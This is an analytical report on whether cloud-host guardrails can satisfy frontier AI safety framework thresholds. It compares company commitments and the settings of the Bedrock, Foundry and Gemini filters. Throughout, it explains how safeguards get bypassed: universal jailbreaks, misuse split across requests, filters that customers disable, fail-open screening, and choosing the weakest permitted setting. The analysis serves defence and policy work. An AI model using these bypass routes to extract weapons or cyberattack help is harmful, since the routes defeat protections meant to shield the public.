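# Can platform guardrails meet the safeguards required at AI capability thresholds?

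## What capability thresholds require and where safeguards can sit

A frontier AI safety framework is a public document in which a company that trains advanced AI models explains how it will manage the most severe risks from those models. Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company commits to extra protections, the required safeguards, before it releases a model. One example is the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR, a nonprofit research organisation that specialises in evaluating AI models, counted twelve published frameworks as of December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found capability thresholds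 in nine of them and protections on deployment in all twelve.

The company that trains a model is its developer. Customers often reach the model through a host, another company that runs it on a cloud service and sells access. A model can be available on several platforms. Anthropic's customer documentation page *Model deprecations* lists four on which Anthropic itself operates Claude, including one each on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Partners operate two more, Amazon Bedrock and a Google-managed service.

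Safeguards can sit in the model or around it. A model-level safeguard is part of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Developers build these safeguards by training the model to refuse certain requests or by removing dangerous material from the training data. A platform-level guardrail is a protection that the service running the model places around it, such as a filter on prompts and answers, a monitoring system, a usage policy, or a check on who the customer is. A company can fix a guardrail without retraining the model. But anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the guardrail, so guardrails offer little protection for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Whether guardrails can satisfy a framework depends first on what it requires, and companies have worded their requirements quite differently.

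### Two thresholds in sequence

A threshold commitment works as an if-then rule. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) splits this rule into two parts. It is a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A model crosses the "enabling capability threshold" if it could enable extreme harm when released without safeguards. The "acceptable deployment threshold" applies to the same model with safeguards in place and determines whether the company may release it. In principle, guardrails don't affect the enabling threshold, because a filter around a model doesn't change the model's capabilities. They count toward the deployment threshold, when the company judges how much risk remains.

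Companies set similar thresholds for enabling biological and chemical weapons, but they measure the model's help against different baselines. The table below gives the wording from Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The wording for OpenAI and Google DeepMind comes from METR's comparison.

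| Developer | Whom the model helps | To do what | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not a subject expert | Reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Other publicly available research and tools |
| Microsoft, "high" level | Someone with a general science education, or a PhD-level expert | Develop and deliver a known threat, or in the expert's case a novel one | Tools and information available today, including open-weight models |
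| OpenAI, "High" level | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain, and deploy, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated in the threshold |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI |

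The baselines in the last column affect how good a guardrail has to be. OpenAI's 2021 baseline is fixed. Microsoft's moves whenever a more capable open-weight model appears, so the same amount of leakage through a filter could count as serious one year and negligible the next. A moving baseline can lead to what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which many models each add a small increment over what already exists and the increments compound. OpenAI's framework also lets it lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor.

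Developers also find it hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them, because it could no longer rule out the need, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its framework, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In practice, the duty to have safeguards ready seems to begin when a developer can no longer rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, some time before anyone has proof that it has.

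### The path of one request

Suppose a biotechnology firm has built an application on a hosted model, and an employee types in a question about a virus. Some safeguards apply before the question arrives. The firm has opened an account, accepted a usage policy that forbids certain purposes, and may have had its identity checked. The account's status then determines which other safeguards apply. Most customers get the standard set, but a few may have trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users a model with some safeguards lifted.

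The question next goes through any guardrails the service has placed in front of the model. These may include a content filter, a general-purpose guardrail that scores prompts and answers for harms such as violence or hate. Customers can usually adjust it. They may also include a dedicated classifier, a separate AI system trained to block help with one dangerous capability. Either guardrail can block the question before it reaches the model.

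If the question passes, the model-level safeguards apply. The model may decline to answer if it has had refusal training, or it may try to help but do so badly if its developer removed dangerous material from the training data.

A model produces its answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. In the design that Anthropic published in October 2024, an output classifier updates its score with each token, so it can act before the answer is complete. It has an advantage over a classifier that checks the input, because a person can disguise the purpose of a question, but a useful answer still has to contain the information they want. Every real-time check adds computation to every request, which makes responses slower and more expensive.

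Slower checks can run after the answer has been sent. Anthropic's 2024 plan included monitoring of this kind, in which a small, inexpensive model scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. These monitors can use more computation on each exchange because no customer is waiting. Anthropic reports that its offline monitors perform better than its real-time guards for this reason, but they cannot intervene while an exchange is under way. A service can also carry out cross-request monitoring at this stage, linking requests over time, sessions or accounts. All of these checks depend on records, so they have little or nothing to examine under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the service discards prompts and answers once it has served the request.

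The last point on the path is the response to a jailbreak, an input that makes the system give help its safeguards should block. A monitor, an outside researcher or a customer may report one, and staff can then retrain a classifier on examples of the attack. If that takes time, Anthropic's plan was to adjust the model's instructions to reinforce its limits and to refer difficult cases to human reviewers. Repairing a guardrail protects later requests but does nothing about an answer that has already reached the wrong person, which is why fast detection matters so much in the frameworks.

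Different companies may control different points on this path. On a partner-operated platform, the developer trained the weights and the host runs the service around them. How the two companies divide duties is a separate subject.

### What must be true before release

Amazon divides its required safeguards into safety measures and security measures. Safety measures are meant to prevent people from eliciting the dangerous capability once the model is in use. Security measures protect the weights and guardrails from anyone who would remove or bypass them. If these measures cannot "appropriately mitigate the risks", Amazon will not deploy the model until it has found others that can. The framework gives one example of adequate mitigation, "preventing reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". This is not strictly a definition, but it is the only concrete standard in the document.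 The most important word is "reliable", because it means that a safeguard that fails occasionally and unpredictably could still pass, while one that fails every time for anyone who knows the method could not.

Amazon then lists its current safety mitigations: screening of training data, alignment training, runtime filters on inputs and outputs, training that makes a model resistant to malicious fine-tuning, and incident response procedures. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, which customers can often do themselves. Amazon describes the filters as "a first and last line of defense" and values them because they allow it to respond rapidly to newly discovered gaps in the model's training.

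Microsoft rates a model low, medium, high or critical for each capability it tracks. A low or medium rating permits deployment with ordinary safeguards, while a high or critical rating triggers further review and mitigation. Microsoft then evaluates the model again, and the rating must have fallen to low or medium. If Microsoft cannot lower it that far, it commits to pausing development and deployment until mitigation methods improve. Senior executives decide whether to deploy the model based on a written case that the risk is low or medium, that the model's marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the mitigations and documentation allow a secure and trustworthy deployment. Microsoft's examples of mitigations include refusal of harmful requests, documentation for those who build on the model, abuse monitoring, and phased release to trusted users.

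OpenAI's current framework is version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It requires a model that reaches the "High" level to have "robust and effective safeguards that sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. In May 2026, the company added a separate governance document for its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) states that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

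How much protection is "sufficient" is open to dispute. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, promised stronger requirements for what sufficient minimisation of risk means in practice. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the new structure but objects that the sections on safeguards generally specify no level of assurance, and concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment. The objection has merit and also applies to other companies. Amazon does not quantify "reliable". Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not specify how many hours of testing a safeguard must withstand or what counts as a pass, because the right bar depends on how good the company's monitoring and response are. That reason is fair, but it leaves the company to judge whether its own safeguards are adequate.

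Anthropic's requirements have changed the most. Under the versions in force until early 2026, a model past certain thresholds had to meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. The company had to show, under seven headings, that its measures made the model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The headings were threat modelling, defence in depth, red-teaming (having testers attack the system as an adversary would), rapid remediation, monitoring, trusted users and third-party environments. The standard remains the most detailed published account of what required safeguards must do.

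Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before the next level. The current version, 3.4, from July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations on chemical and biological weapons but does not guarantee that it will. It attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which careless developers would set the level of risk if careful ones stopped.

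Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training build known chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers at least as robust as its first generation, access controls for exempted users, red-teaming, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws) and threat intelligence. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using their products or stealing their model weights. For models that could substitute for the world's few leading weapons specialists, the argument must also cover well-resourced and well-staffed attackers. Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls too rigid for future models and prefers to specify the argument a developer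 should be able to make.

The policy also leaves Anthropic free to pause when no clause requires it to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

The Google DeepMind and xAI wording here comes from the versions METR compared in December 2025. Google DeepMind defines its "Critical Capability Levels" as levels at which models or systems may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", so anything that lowers the risk could count as a safeguard. In an earlier version, Google added that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, a condition much like the one Anthropic has since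 made explicit. xAI's approach is more quantitative, with thresholds and metrics for malicious use and loss of control, but xAI says only that it "may utilize" them, which is a weak commitment.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI regulates how companies set thresholds but leaves much of the content to them. Under Measure 4.1 of its safety and security chapter, signatories define tiers for each systemic risk in terms of model capabilities, and may add the model's propensities or an estimate of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes their thresholds. Because the law holds developers to their own wording, vague wording gives a regulator less to enforce.

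### Inside the model or around it

None of this wording requires a company to build its safeguards into the model's weights. Amazon lists runtime filters beside alignment training and ranks neither above the other as a way of meeting the threshold. Anthropic's recommendation for known chemical and biological weapons goes further. It calls for "restrictions on model behavior, and/or" measures for quickly detecting and acting on violations of the usage policy, together with a strong case that jailbreaks cannot reliably and sustainably defeat them. Read literally, the "and/or" would let a developer rely on detection and enforcement alone if it could make that case. Like the other companies, OpenAI commits to a result, which is to "minimize" risk.

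When Anthropic mapped its protections to the ASL-3 standard, it listed four under defence in depth: real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, a bug bounty and threat intelligence. All four sit outside the model's weights, and Anthropic called the classifiers "central" to its deployment protections. For at least one major developer, then, a platform-level guardrail already provides much of the protection that a capability threshold requires.

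Some passages in Microsoft's framework do suggest that the requirement applies to the model itself. Microsoft commits to re-evaluate "the model" after mitigation and to confirm that its "capabilities" rate low or medium. On a strict reading, an external filter could never achieve this, because it leaves the model's capabilities unchanged. Other parts of the framework support a looser reading. A model rates "low" for weapons risk if it "does not respond" to the relevant queries, which describes its behaviour, and the assessment of a model's risk level can include the effect of system-level mitigations. Microsoft probably rates the model as deployed, with its protections on, but the framework is unclear on this.

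Anthropic's ASL-2, an older and lower tier that the company kept in place under ASL-3, comes closest to requiring model-level safeguards. It included automated detection and training models to refuse requests to help cause harm, so a company following it could not have relied on platform guardrails alone. But ASL-2 required only general refusal training and did not specify how well that training had to hold up. The stricter requirement, robustness to persistent misuse, applied to the system as a whole.

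In practice, the need for defence in depth is a greater constraint than where safeguards sit. The ASL-3 standard requires a series of layers, each catching attempts that got past the one before. A single guardrail cannot meet this requirement, however good it is, and neither can refusal training alone. Several guardrails might, provided the same attack does not defeat them all.

### Whose models a framework covers

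A framework binds the company that wrote it, and usually only for the models that company trains. Amazon limits its commitments to frontier models "developed by Amazon", so its promise not to deploy a model past a threshold without adequate safeguards does not cover Anthropic's Claude, which Amazon Bedrock also serves. Anthropic's own promise covers Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic's risk reports cover all its publicly deployed models, and the officer responsible for its policy reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with that policy.

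Microsoft screens a slightly wider range of models. It screens its own most advanced models, using the scope of the EU AI Act and the California and New York laws, and other companies' models that it has substantially fine-tuned. Fine-tuning counts as substantial when it uses more than one third of the computation used to train the base model. If the developer has not disclosed that figure, Microsoft assumes 10^25 floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), so fine-tuning counts as substantial above about 3.3 × 10^24.

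Ordinary fine-tuning uses a small fraction of the original computation, so few adapted models will need an assessment under the one-third rule. The default for models whose original computation is undisclosed can be much stricter. If a third-party model had actually used 10^26 operations, the default would trigger an assessment when fine-tuning reached about 3 per cent of that figure. Neither version of the rule applies to a third-party model that Microsoft hosts unchanged. Microsoft's broader AI governance programme still covers such a model, since it includes models the company deploys as well as those it develops, but the thresholds and the rule about low or medium risk belong to the frontier framework.

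The developer has made the threshold commitment, but on partner-operated platforms the host controls the guardrails. Anthropic anticipated this in the ASL-3 standard, which required it to document how its models would meet every criterion in a partner's environment, even one with "a different set of safeguards".

### Six tests for a guardrail

The texts above support six conditions that a guardrail should meet to serve as a required safeguard. No company or regulator has published this list. It is an interpretation of texts that different authors wrote for different purposes, and some conditions have firmer support than others. Much of the detail comes from the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic has replaced the policy that contained this standard, but it still commits to protections at least as strong as those it built to meet the standard.

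1. The safeguard covers the capability. Amazon directs its safety measures at the critical capability it has observed, and Microsoft tailors mitigations to observed risks. The ASL-3 standard begins by requiring the developer to map the ways an adversary could cause a catastrophe with the system. A guardrail can be strong and still cover too little. The ASL-3 threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the first classifiers that Anthropic deployed under it dealt only with biological ones. Coverage also depends on which thresholds a developer has set. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI each have one for cyberattacks, whereas the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy include none specific to them.

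2. It holds under sustained attack. This condition has the clearest support: "persistent attempts" in the ASL-3 standard, "reliable elicitation" in Amazon's framework, and "reliably, sustainably circumvent" in Anthropic's current policy. None of these demands perfection. Anthropic's reasoning is that building such a weapon takes a long time and involves many steps that can go wrong, so an attacker needs help again and again. One leaked fact, particularly one available in a library, adds little. The greater danger is a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of harmful requests and gives the attacker dependable help from start to finish. Anthropic also discounts jailbreaks that leave the model much less capable, since a confused assistant is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

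3. The customer cannot switch it off. Amazon's security measures protect guardrails against removal, but the wording concerns unauthorised access by malicious actors. A paying customer who lowers a filter through an ordinary settings page has authorised access, so the condition extends Amazon's text beyond its letter. The ASL-3 standard gives better support. It permits a version with reduced safeguards only for trusted users, and only where other controls, such as vetting, monitoring and log retention, give equivalent assurance. If every customer can get the same reduction by changing a setting, that rule has no effect. Fine-tuning raises the same problem by another route: Anthropic warned that a system might be unable to pass red-teaming if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation.

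4. It detects misuse spread over time. The frameworks support this one mostly by implication. If the dangerous kind of help consists of repeated interactions over weeks or months, then a guardrail that judges each request separately may never see the danger. The hardest case is split misuse, in which someone divides a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. The ASL-3 standard requires monitoring and prompt remediation, with any necessary retention of logs, and Microsoft includes abuse monitoring among its mitigations. Neither text refers to split misuse by name, and a company could probably claim to comply with a monitor that looks at one conversation at a time. On Anthropic's own account of the threat, such a monitor would fall short.

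5. It applies wherever the model can be reached. The support is the ASL-3 criterion on third-party environments. Anthropic's current recommendation has a similar breadth, since the developer's argument must cover harm through its "product surfaces" and through stolen weights. An attacker will look for the least protected route, so the weakest platform sets the level of protection for the model as a whole. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its real-time classifiers were consistent across environments, while offline monitoring and rapid response ran everywhere "with some technical implementation differences". No platform-level guardrail can meet this condition once the weights are public.

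6. Someone tests it after it is applied. Amazon separates the evaluation that finds the outer limit of a model's abilities from a later "safeguards evaluation", and its senior leadership reviews the latter before deciding on release. Microsoft re-rates the model after mitigation. The ASL-3 standard calls for red-teaming that shows attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to extract dangerous help consistently. For a guardrail, the thing to test is the configuration that customers actually use, because a classifier that did well in the laboratory may sit behind different settings on a live platform. Testing also has to continue, since attackers do. Anthropic set itself the goal of an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties combined, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it met the goal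 in October 2026. It built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

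## Content filters that customers can adjust

A content filter is usually the first guardrail that a cloud AI customer comes across. It is a classification model, separate from the one that writes the answers, and it blocks text that scores at or above a level the customer has chosen. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all supply such filters with the models they host. As an example of everyday use, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes an online shop that wants its assistant to avoid inappropriate language. A safeguard at a capability threshold has the harder job of stopping a determined person from getting help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

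### How the filters score a request

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails rates how likely a text is to belong to each of several harmful categories. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* reference page lists six: insults, hate, sexual material, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks (attempts to override a model's instructions). According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the filter rates this likelihood as none, low, medium or high for every category, so one sentence can rate high for hate and medium for violence. The customer then picks a filter strength for each category. Low strength blocks only text rated high, medium strength also blocks text rated medium, and high strength blocks everything except text rated none. A strength of "none" blocks nothing.

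According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, Microsoft Foundry rates the severity of violence, hate, sexual material and self-harm in a text as safe, low, medium or high. The customer sets a threshold for each category, separately for prompts and answers. Foundry also has "prompt shields", which look for jailbreaks and give a yes-or-no result. A filter can either block flagged text or annotate it, in which case the text goes through and the customer's software receives the rating.

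Agents are models that act by calling software tools, which gives the filters more to check. Microsoft lists four places where a guardrail can scan an agent's work: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checks were still in preview in June 2026. An agent's guardrail replaces the one on its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, a customer's guardrail scans for violence in the user's input and the final output but has no tool checks, so the agent's exchanges with its tools go unscanned.

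Google's Gemini models have filters for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, each text receives a probability score and a severity score between 0 and 1 in each category, which the filter sorts into negligible, low, medium and high. In Google's example, the filter deletes an answer that scores 0.95 for probability (high) and 0.43 for severity (medium) in the dangerous content category. The same answer scores 0.28 for the severity of hate speech, which counts as low and would trigger a block only at the strictest setting.

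Whether a filter blocks a text can depend on how the customer sets it up. If the customer configures Google's filter through the programming interface, the default method blocks a text when either its probability of harm or its severity reaches the filter's threshold. If the customer uses the web console, the filter considers only probability. A text that is probably harmless but would be very serious if it were not can therefore be blocked under the first setup and allowed under the second. Requests relevant to an AI capability threshold may often be of this kind.

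Google also sells Model Armor, a separate screening service. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* lists the same four categories, along with child sexual abuse material, jailbreaks, sensitive data and malicious links. The customer sets the confidence level at which the service flags text and chooses whether it blocks flagged text or only logs it.

The labels on these settings are easy to misread. "High" is the strictest setting on Bedrock but the most lenient active one on Foundry and Model Armor, where it flags only the most severe or most certain cases. In June 2026, Microsoft's own overview had the labels backwards. It called "low" the least restrictive setting, although "low" flags everything from low severity upward and so blocks the most. A customer who trusted the label could have weakened a filter while trying to strengthen it.

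### Whether the categories reach weapons and cyberattacks

None of the three hosts has a filter category specifically for biological weapons, chemical weapons or the development of software exploits, though weapons come up in broader categories. Microsoft lists weapons and terrorism under violence. In Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, a guide for app developers, "dangerous content" includes instructions for weapons and illegal goods. On Bedrock, the violence and misconduct categories seem most likely to catch such requests.

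The scoring is a bigger problem than the list of topics. Microsoft rates content "safe" when it uses violent or otherwise sensitive terms in a general, journalistic, scientific, medical or similar professional context. Foundry never blocks content rated safe, whatever settings the customer chooses. That rule sensibly lets historians and doctors work, but most of the help that would give someone a biological weapon would also read like science. The scale is built around offensive or violent language, so it doesn't measure how much a laboratory protocol would add to a person's abilities.

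Exploit development fits the categories even less well, since working attack code doesn't have to contain anything hateful, sexual or violent. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes how one service tier extends Bedrock's filters to code-related content, but the general categories stay the same. All these filters might catch a user who states a harmful purpose, but they cover the dangerous capability itself only partially and by accident.

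Google states that all Gemini models have built-in protections against severe harms, including cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and that customers cannot modify or disable them. Yet the system-level filters listed in the same guide cover only prohibited content, such as child sexual abuse material, and sensitive personal data. The protections on weapons and cyberattacks may come from the model's training, an undisclosed classifier, or both. Either way, they are not part of the content filter that customers adjust.

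### Defaults and permission to change them

| Service | Before the customer does anything | Weakest setting without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | No guardrail until the customer creates one | No filtering in any harm category |
| Microsoft Foundry, for models that Azure sells | Blocks medium and high severity in prompts and answers | Blocks high severity only, with the jailbreak shield off |
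| Gemini's adjustable filters, from Gemini 2.5 Flash onward | Off | Off |
| Google Model Armor | Not in use until the customer sets it up | Logs without blocking, or not in use |

Customers build a Bedrock guardrail in a series of steps, and Posey (2025), in *Creating AI Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock, Part 2*, describes adding content filters as an optional step. A customer who never builds a guardrail therefore appears to run without these filters. Customers who do build one get reasonable starting values. The console defaults to medium strength for the five harm categories and high for prompt attacks, according to *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, a page from Turbot, which sells cloud-management tools.

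Microsoft is the strictest of the three. Its filters are on by default, and ordinary customers can change the thresholds for violence, hate, sexual material and self-harm but cannot remove those controls. Customers need approval to switch a filter off or reduce it to annotation, and only "managed customers" may apply. In December 2025 Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers, so anyone without that status could not apply.

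Any customer can still turn off the jailbreak shield without approval. The approval rule also covers only models that Azure sells directly. For some other catalogue models on Foundry's older portal, Microsoft provides a toggle that switches off filtering for an individual endpoint. Creating a guardrail requires an account-owner role, but a request can override the deployment's configuration by naming any other existing one. Staff on one project may therefore be able to use a lenient configuration that their company made for another.

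Google Cloud leaves its adjustable filters off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onward, although one code sample on the documentation page that lists this default still shows blocking at medium, probably left over from an older default. Customers need no permission to leave the filters off. Oddly, Google restricts access to a similar setting that also blocks nothing but still returns the filters' scores, which customers could use for monitoring.

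Google's *Safety settings* attributes the default to the model's "inherent safety". By default, then, Google relies on the safeguards inside the model and treats the filter as an extra. Google Cloud recommends the default settings for "workflows where no malicious input is expected", but capability thresholds are set on the assumption that malicious input will come. Google Cloud also accepts that motivated attackers may still succeed with jailbreaks.

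### Models from other developers

A host's filters may not cover models from other companies, as with Claude on Microsoft's Foundry. Foundry's guardrails apply to models "sold by Azure", and Microsoft classes Claude as a non-Microsoft product from its "partners and community" range. In May 2026 Microsoft told customers that Foundry had no built-in content filtering for Claude at deployment, and advised them to configure their own. Microsoft's page on default safety policies describes the default configuration as applying to "all models", but the specific statement about Claude is safer to rely on. A customer who moved an application from an OpenAI model to Claude on Foundry could have lost a filter without changing any settings.

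The missing content filter matters less for dangerous capabilities than it appears to, because it covered general harms, and classifiers more relevant to capability thresholds remained in place. Anthropic runs the Claude service on Foundry, and its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* refers to content that the company's own safety systems flag for review. Microsoft notes that Claude Fable 5 also has input and output classifiers that can refuse requests under policies on dual-use material, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Whether a host applies a content filter is therefore a poor guide to how well a model is protected against catastrophic misuse.

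In August 2025, Google Cloud offered built-in enforcement through Model Armor only for Gemini. Customers using another developer's model could still send text to Model Armor for a verdict, but they had to write the software that requested the verdict and acted on it. Amazon Bedrock's documentation describes filters on the inputs and outputs of foundation models in general, and customers must create the guardrail themselves, regardless of who trained the model.

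### Errors, cost and upkeep

A filter can miss harmful text or block a harmless request, an error called a false positive. A more sensitive setting reduces misses but increases false positives. Google Cloud's advice on Model Armor describes the false-positive risk as very low at the "high" setting, moderate at "medium and above", and high at "low and above", but gives no measured rates. It advises against "low and above", the most sensitive setting, for general harm categories and suggests that customers start at the lenient end.

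Hosts lean this way because, when dangerous requests are rare, a filter can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose a service handles a million requests, ten of which seek serious harm, and its filter wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will block about 10,000 harmless requests to catch at most ten dangerous ones. Most customers will hear complaints about the wrongly blocked requests and never see a dangerous one, so a customer who tunes the filter by its effect on the business will usually loosen it.

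Google Cloud claims that its adjustable filters are robust against jailbreaks because they are independent of the model. Independence helps because an attacker has to get past two systems instead of one, but it doesn't show that the filter can withstand a direct attack. Google offers no test results alongside the claim, and it acknowledges that the filters may miss some harmful content.

Another weakness is that some filters check messages one at a time, so they can do little about misuse split across several messages. Google Cloud states that Model Armor treats every prompt and response independently and doesn't track the conversation. Microsoft says that Foundry's harm checks on prompts cover the latest user message.

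Google's adjustable filters also don't get the quick updates that Amazon values in runtime filters. Each filter is tied to one model version, and Google Cloud does not update it after that version is released. If an attacker finds a weakness in the filter, it could last as long as the model version does, although Google may be able to respond through other protections.

Delay and price also discourage thorough checking. Microsoft estimates that guardrails add 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they scan. Few users would notice this in a chatbot that checks each input and output once. An agent that also calls tools 20 times, with a check on every call and response, goes through 42 checks, which add about two to four seconds if they run one after another. Microsoft advises busy services to begin with only essential controls. Google's Model Armor also adds delay, and Google charges for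 it.

A guardrail can also fail without anyone choosing to weaken it. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the screening step and continues with the request if Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error. Putting availability first is normal for a commercial service, but for a required safeguard it would be safer to refuse the request until the check is working again. The command that connects Model Armor to a project also starts it in logging mode, so it blocks nothing until the customer changes the mode.

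Microsoft and Google both tell customers to test their own configurations. This is good advice for a shop or a bank, but it leaves the sixth test, evaluating the safeguard as people actually use it, to thousands of customers who made no promise about capability thresholds. On Foundry, an ordinary customer can choose one of three thresholds for prompts and one for answers in each of four harm categories. That makes 3^8, or 6,561, combinations, and twice as many with the jailbreak shield either on or off. A developer is not going to test them all, but it could test the one that matters, which is the weakest combination Microsoft allows.

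### Minimum settings within an organisation

Hosts let large customers hold their own staff to a standard. In Google's Model Armor, an administrator can set a minimum level, called a floor setting, for a whole organisation, a folder of projects or a single project. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor floor settings*, the purpose is to stop individual developers from lowering their company's security standards, whether by accident or on purpose. Bedrock can also enforce guardrails across an organisation.

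Google Cloud's floor settings are a weaker minimum than their name suggests. According to *Configure floor settings*, a project's own settings override those it inherits, and a project can disable the inherited settings altogether. A company can limit who holds the role that makes such changes, so the floor settings do offer protection if it assigns that role carefully.

The problem with organisation-wide enforcement at capability thresholds is that the administrator works for the customer. A bank's administrator can set a strict minimum so that no team can launch an unfiltered chatbot, which protects the bank from its own employees' mistakes. But a small group that opens an account to get help with a weapon appoints its own administrator, who can require no filtering, so this enforcement does not protect the public from the customer.

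### Why the weakest permitted setting counts

Suppose a host has 1,000 customer accounts and a content filter that blocks 90 per cent of the harmful requests it checks. The filter is on for 990 accounts, and customers have turned it off for the other ten. If 1,000 harmful requests were spread evenly over the accounts, the filter would check 990 and block 891. The remaining 99 would get through, along with the ten sent to accounts without the filter. The host could truthfully report that it had blocked 89 per cent of harmful requests.

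Someone planning an attack needs only one of the ten unfiltered accounts, where the filter blocks nothing. The attacker may not even need to find one, because anyone who can open a new account can choose its settings. Raising the share of filtered accounts from 99 to 99.9 per cent would improve the host's average but make no difference to this attacker.

Let b(s) be the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks at setting s, and let S be the set of settings an attacker can get. The filter's protection against that attacker is the smallest value of b(s) in S, regardless of how many customers use each setting. Approval rules matter because they make S smaller for people the host has not vetted. On Azure's own models, the weakest setting an unvetted customer can get blocks only high-severity content, with the jailbreak shield off. Unvetted customers can turn off Bedrock's filters and Gemini's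 adjustable filters entirely, so the protection there is zero.

This reasoning applies to people who control an account. A member of the public who uses a shop's chatbot cannot change the shop's filter settings. Adjustable filters can therefore reduce casual misuse of other companies' applications, where the average matters. But the frameworks are concerned with persistent attackers, for whom opening an account is a small part of the effort. Only the model itself, guardrails that customers cannot change, or checks on who may open an account can stop these attackers from misusing an unfiltered account.

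### The case for letting customers adjust

The hosts have good reasons to make filters adjustable. Whether a text is harmful often depends on where it appears. Google gives the example of a video game, whose writers may reasonably want dialogue that the filter rates as dangerous. A company that moderates online abuse has to feed abusive messages to its model, and a crisis service has to discuss self-harm. Some customers already run their own moderation, and Google suggests they turn off automatic blocking and use the filter's scores in those systems. One fixed setting would be too strict for many of these customers and too loose for a children's app.

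This argument is persuasive for general harms. The customer knows its audience better than the host does, and much of the harm from a bad setting falls on the customer, through offended users or a damaged reputation. Neither reason applies to weapons of mass destruction. The harm would fall on people who have no connection with the customer, and very few customers have a legitimate need for the most dangerous help. Those who do, such as some biosecurity researchers, can go through vetting instead of changing the filter settings themselves.

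Hosts already accept that some protections should not be adjustable. Model Armor lets customers relax its filter for hate speech but not the one for child sexual abuse material, and Google does not let customers adjust Gemini's core protections against weapons and cyberattacks. A host can therefore let a game studio generate violent dialogue without letting any customer turn off a check on pathogen design.

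## Classifiers built to block dangerous capabilities

A dedicated classifier covers a much narrower range of content than a content filter, and ordinary customers cannot change its settings. It scores text on whether it would help someone do one dangerous thing, such as make a biological weapon or break into a computer system, even if the wording is calm or scientific. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the models these classifiers protect but has also published extensively on how the classifiers fail.

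### From written rules to a working classifier

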